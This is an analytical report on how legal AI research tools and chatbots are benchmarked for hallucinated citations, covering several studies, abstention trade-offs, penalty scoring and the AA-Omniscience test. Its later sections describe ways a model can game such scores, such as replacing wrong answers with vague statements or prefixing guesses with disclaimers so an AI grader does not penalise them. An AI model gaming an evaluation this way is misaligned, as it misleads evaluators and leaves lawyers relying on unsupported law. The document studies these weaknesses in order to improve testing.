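
The Vals graders gave partial marks, so an 80% accuracy score does not mean that 20% of answers contained false law. The authoritativeness scores combine missing, weak and irrelevant citations rather than counting invented cases, and the guidance allowed two marks out of three for citing law that had been amended or superseded. The Stanford graders would have called many such answers hallucinated. The difference between Westlaw's 42% in 2024 and about 80% for other products in 2025 therefore does not measure progress.

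Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters is in the results. Vals invited the most widely used research vendors and let participants withdraw before publication. Some vendors that had signed up for legal research in an earlier Vals study chose not to join this one, though Vals does not name them. Letting participants withdraw tends to make the published results look better, because a company that expects a poor score can leave. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

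### Errors left in finished work

The Stanford and Vals studies graded the tools' output, but courts see work that a person has produced with a tool and perhaps checked. A randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), *AI-Powered Lawyering*, came closer to measuring that. Law students completed six legal tasks using Vincent AI (a legal product built on RAG), OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI. Both tools improved the overall quality of the work and made students more productive in five of the six tasks.

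Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also introduced some hallucinations. Those who used Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations as those who worked without AI. This is consistent with retrieval protecting against invented authority, but the trial can't isolate that effect because the two tools differed in their underlying models as well as in whether they searched. It also can't separate the tool's accuracy from the students' checking, since a tool that often errs may leave few mistakes in the final work if its links make them easy to catch.

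### Eight ChatGPT models

Self-represented litigants mostly use general chatbots, for which the evidence covers a longer period. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu and colleagues at Princeton gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The researchers based the prompts on real filings that contained AI errors. One prompt asks for an objection to a judge's recommendation against waiving court fees, sets out the plaintiff's finances, and adds, "Cite relevant cases to support the objection."

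The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers checked them in CourtListener and Westlaw and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the volume and page.

| Model | Hallucinated citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 models | About 25% |
| Best GPT-4o release, mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% |

The increase in the rate of hallucinated citations from the best GPT-4o release to GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The effect is larger across a whole document, because the models wrote about eleven citations per document on average. If errors were independent, 13% of documents with eleven citations would contain at least one hallucinated citation at the GPT-4o rate, and 53% would at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors probably cluster, which would lower both figures, but newer models also write more citations per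 document, which would raise the GPT-5.1 figure.

The choice of cases may explain some of the increase. The real cases that GPT-3.5 cited were mostly landmarks, with a median of more than 500 later citations. For GPT-4o models, the median fell as low as 105. Less famous decisions can suit a client's facts better, but a model relying only on its training data is more likely to get them wrong, and a reader without a paid database will find them harder to check.

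These rates are minimums for misuse of authority, because the test does not catch real cases cited for something they do not hold. At least two of the 92 prompts are variations on the same fee-waiver objection, so the set covers fewer than 92 distinct situations.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem will not correct itself as models improve, but their data show only that one company's default models got much better and then somewhat worse. GPT-5.1, the last model tested, still invented citations at about a quarter of GPT-3.5's rate. The experiment did not include the GPT-6 models that people use now.

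The experiment also did not score what the models left out. A model can lower its share of invented citations by knowing more law, by citing only famous cases, or by leaving difficult points without authority. Any of these could produce the same 1.23% figure, but the first model would help a litigant with a difficult point to prove much more than the other two.

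## Measuring abstention against helpfulness

A model can have a low rate of invented citations because it has learned more law or because it answers fewer questions. To distinguish these causes, a test has to record whether a correct authority was available for each question, which gives five possible outcomes. The table shows these outcomes for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 5,314 items of Demir's CaseHOLD test. The counts are approximate and were calculated from the rates published in October 2026.

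| What the model did | Right holding available (3,644 items) | No right holding (1,670 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Cited the right holding | 3,127 | Not possible |
| Cited a wrong holding | 364 | 631 |
| Declined | 153 | 1,039 |

Gemini's wrong-pick rate of 38% and false-abstention rate of 4% both leave out the 364 items where it chose a wrong holding even though the right one was listed.

Neither the false-abstention rate nor the error rate is enough on its own, because a tool can get the first to zero by always citing something and the second to zero by never citing anything. Accuracy can also mislead. If it counts only correct citations, guessing never lowers the score. If it also credits declining when there is nothing to cite, a tool that declined every item in this test would still be 31% accurate.

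Two of Demir's decision models had similar accuracy but cited wrong holdings at different rates. With the "none" option included, d1-ultra was right on 73.6% of items and pplx-decider on 73.1%. The published rates imply that pplx-decider cited a wrong holding in about 26% of items, compared with about 20% for d1-ultra, but declined less often when the right holding was there. At k = 5, the total penalty per 1,000 items is about 1,300 for pplx-decider and 1,060 for d1-ultra.

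### Penalty scoring

A test can discourage guessing in the same way as a training reward, by giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −m for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score when the probability of being right exceeds m/(1 + m), which equals the reject-option threshold when m = k − 1. Subtracting the reject-option penalties of 0, 1 and k from 1 gives scores of +1, 0 and −(k − 1), so both scales rank tools in the same order.

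This scheme gives no points for declining when no right authority exists, although declining is then the best possible reply. If a test labels the questions that have no answer, it can award +1 for declining them. A tool's score is then the number of questions minus the penalty Demir uses, which is the number of unnecessary reviews plus k times the number of wrong citations.

The next table applies penalty scoring to the 2024 results in *Hallucination-Free?*, with the GPT-4 figures from AI for Lawyers. An accurate response earns 1 point, an incomplete one earns 0, and a hallucinated one loses m points. The totals are per 100 questions.

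| Tool | Score at m = 1 (k = 2) | Score at m = 4 (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 48 | −3 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 9 | −90 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −123 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 3 | −48 |
| A tool that never answers | 0 | 0 |

Lexis+ AI stays ahead of the other products, but Ask Practical Law AI moves from last to second, overtaking Westlaw's tool once k exceeds about 2.4. Above a k of about 4.8, a tool that never answered would rank above all of them.

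The test had only 202 questions, so chance could explain some of these gaps. At m = 1, each score is uncertain by roughly 12 points either way, and the bottom three are too close to rank. At m = 4, the uncertainty for Lexis+ AI is about 25 points, so its score of −3 is indistinguishable from 0. The 42-point gap between Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw is only slightly larger than chance could explain.

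The scores also depend on the study's labels. A response labeled hallucinated could be a long, useful answer with one false sentence, so the right k for a whole response may be lower than for a single citation. As many as 22 of Ask Practical Law AI's roughly 40 accurate responses could be refusals of false-premise questions. Those refusals deserve credit, but they would not help a user whose question has an answer.

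### The share of questions with no answer

The ranking of two tools can also depend on how many questions in the test have no right authority. Suppose tool A has a wrong-pick rate of 40% and a false-abstention rate of 5%, while tool B has rates of 20% and 25%. Let q be the share of questions with no right authority. Counting only these two errors, the average cost per question is

A: 0.40kq + 0.05(1 − q)

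B: 0.20kq + 0.25(1 − q).

Tool B is cheaper when 0.20kq > 0.20(1 − q), which means k > (1 − q)/q.

| Share with no right authority (q) | B is better when k exceeds | Cost per 1,000 questions at k = 5: A | Cost per 1,000 questions at k = 5: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 245 | 325 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 635 | 475 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,025 | 625 |

A firm with k = 5 should choose tool A if one question in ten has no answer and tool B if three in ten do. On a test where every question has an answer, tool B can never score higher than tool A, however high k is.

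Leaving out the third error, a wrong citation when a right one was available, can distort the comparison. On the two rates alone, Jev beats Gemini in Demir's test once k exceeds about 6. The break-even point rises to about 25 when all wrong citations count.

Demir set q at 31% by design, and about 11% of the Stanford questions had false premises. Neither figure is an estimate of what lawyers ask. Vendors are in the best position to find out, and *Hallucination-Free?* urges them to be open about the mix of questions they receive. A vendor could have lawyers thoroughly research a random sample of real questions and count those with no authority on point. Until then, test results should list the error rates separately, not as a single blended score, so that readers can apply their own q.

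The number of unanswerable questions matters as well as their share. If a tool has a wrong-pick rate of 20% on 22 such questions, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 250 questions.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, is the best-known general test that penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics across six broad subjects, including law. One question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case. The models answer closed-book, with instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

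The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is penalty scoring with m = 1, so it corresponds to k = 2 and a threshold of 50%. A separate hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong/(wrong + partly right + declined).

In the first results, from November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score of 36 models, at only 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could address this by halving the penalty for wrong answers. That would lower the threshold for answering to a one-in-three chance of being right, which is even less suitable for law.

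Scores have risen a great deal since then. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The table shows the leaders in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 at another setting, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
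| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked the newer Claude Fable 5.2 first on accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong, more than four times as many errors. With k = 5, Carbon would score about 40 and Fable 5.1 about −20. Fable 5.1 scores higher only if k is below about 1.5.

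The hallucination rate is misleading by itself, because a model that knows very little can keep it low by declining to answer almost every question. In an earlier snapshot from 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

For legal research, AA-Omniscience is mainly useful for choosing a tool's underlying model. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with modest knowledge but a low hallucination rate may work well with search, because it is more likely to look things up when it should. But every question in the test has an answer, so it doesn't measure what a model does when no authority exists.

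Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work, built with the legal AI company Harvey. It has 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement. This rule is strict about quality but does little to encourage abstention. If a blank also gets no credit, a flawed memo scores no lower than a missing one, as with k = 1.

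### Partial, vague and hedged replies

Tests score partly correct answers differently. The Stanford researchers counted a correct answer to part of the question as correct. AA-Omniscience gives a partly correct answer 0, the same as declining to answer. If the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. Section numbers must match exactly, so citing section 314.4 when the answer is section 314.4(h) would presumably count as wrong, although a lawyer could find the right paragraph in seconds.

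If partial answers score zero, a model can raise its net score by being less specific. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20, for a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 50%. If it replaces ten of the wrong answers with statements that are true but too general, the net score rises to 50 and the rate falls to 25%. The reader benefits from seeing ten fewer errors but gets no additional right answers.

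Vague writing can also improve a tool's score on tests that check only citations. A memo with 20 legal propositions might cite an authority for each and get 16 right, which is an error rate of 20%. A second version might cite authorities for only ten, get nine right, and support the rest with phrases such as "courts have generally held". Its error rate is 10%, but it correctly supports only nine propositions instead of 16, and the ten without citations aren't marked as lacking authority. A test can catch this by counting propositions instead of citations and sorting them into four groups: correctly supported, incorrectly supported, marked as lacking authority, and unsupported without a mark.

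Hedged guesses cause a different problem when an AI model does the grading. The grading prompt for AA-Omniscience includes an example reply with an admission of not knowing who proposed a thought experiment, followed by "but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". The grader must record this reply as not attempted, and the stated reason is the admission of ignorance. One of the two names is right, but the same reason would apply if both were wrong.

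Under the same rule, a legal test would not penalize a reply such as "I can't confirm this, but you could cite *Dunmore v. Lakeland Freight Co.*" A model could then avoid every penalty by putting a disclaimer before each guess. If 40 of a tool's 100 wrong citations came with disclaimers, even a grader that followed its instructions perfectly would count only 60 errors.

A better method is to record separately whether the reply named an authority and whether it expressed doubt. Evaluators can then grade any named authority as right or wrong regardless of the doubt, and report how many of the wrong ones came with a warning.

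People also need to check the grading. The Stanford researchers rejected automatic grading because deciding whether a source supports a proposition takes legal judgement, and because the cause of an error was often outside the cited document. For example, a later case might have superseded the cited one. An AI grader given only the reply and the cited opinion would miss this, however well it handled hedges.

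### Whether readers act on a warning

All these scores assume that someone will do the research when a tool leaves a gap or gives a warning. There is little direct evidence on this from legal work. Even the randomised trial with law students could not isolate the effect of the students' checking.

*Relying on the Unreliable* found, in experiments outside law, that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty. A plain, unhedged statement can therefore have much the same effect as a confident one, which is a reason to mark doubtful citations explicitly.

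Court records show that some people carry on after a warning, as the lawyer in *LeTennier* did, but that warning came from an opponent rather than a tool. The records also can't show how often warnings work, because a lawyer who heeds one and removes the citation never appears in a sanctions decision.

The answer affects whether a tool should show a doubtful citation with a flag or leave it out. Suppose a citation has a 60% chance of being right and k is 10. Leaving it out costs one review. If the tool shows it with a flag, some share u of readers will use it unchecked, at an average cost of 10 × 0.4 = 4. The others will check it, and having a lead might halve the cost of their review to 0.5. The flag is the better choice when

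4u + 0.5(1 − u) < 1,

which means that u must be below 1/7, or about 14%. If more than one reader in seven ignores flags, the tool should withhold the citation.

A trial could measure u by giving lawyers the same draft in three versions: one with doubtful citations unmarked, one with them flagged, and one with them replaced by marked gaps. It would record the wrong citations in the finished briefs, the correct ones that lawyers removed, and the time they spent. These measurements would also help estimate the cost of a review, which is half of what is needed to measure k.

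### Figures a product test should publish

Demir argues that the choice between wrong citations and reviews belongs to the lawyer or firm, and that tests should therefore publish the wrong-pick and false-abstention rates next to accuracy. To make that choice, a buyer would need these figures:

1. The product version, the test dates, the collection searched, and who ran and paid for the test.
2. The number of questions in each of the five outcomes, with separate counts for false premises and for searches that missed an authority in the collection.
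3. The wrong-pick rate, the false-abstention rate and the rate of wrong citations when a right one was available, each with its margin of error.
4. The share of test questions with no right authority, and an estimate of that share among real users' questions.
5. Wrong citations divided into fabricated authorities, real authorities that do not support the point, and outdated law.
6. The number of legal propositions that were rightly supported, wrongly supported, marked as gaps, or left without support or a mark.
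7. The total cost at k = 1, 5 and 10, beside the cost of always citing and never citing.
8. Coverage and selective risk at several thresholds, with the calibration error and AUROC, if the tool gives probabilities.
9. All of these results by jurisdiction and type of source, where there are enough questions.
10. How often repeated runs of the same question changed the outcome.
11. The rule for grading partial and hedged replies, and how often the graders agreed with lawyers.
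12. The share of flagged citations that users checked, and the number of wrong ones left in their finished work.
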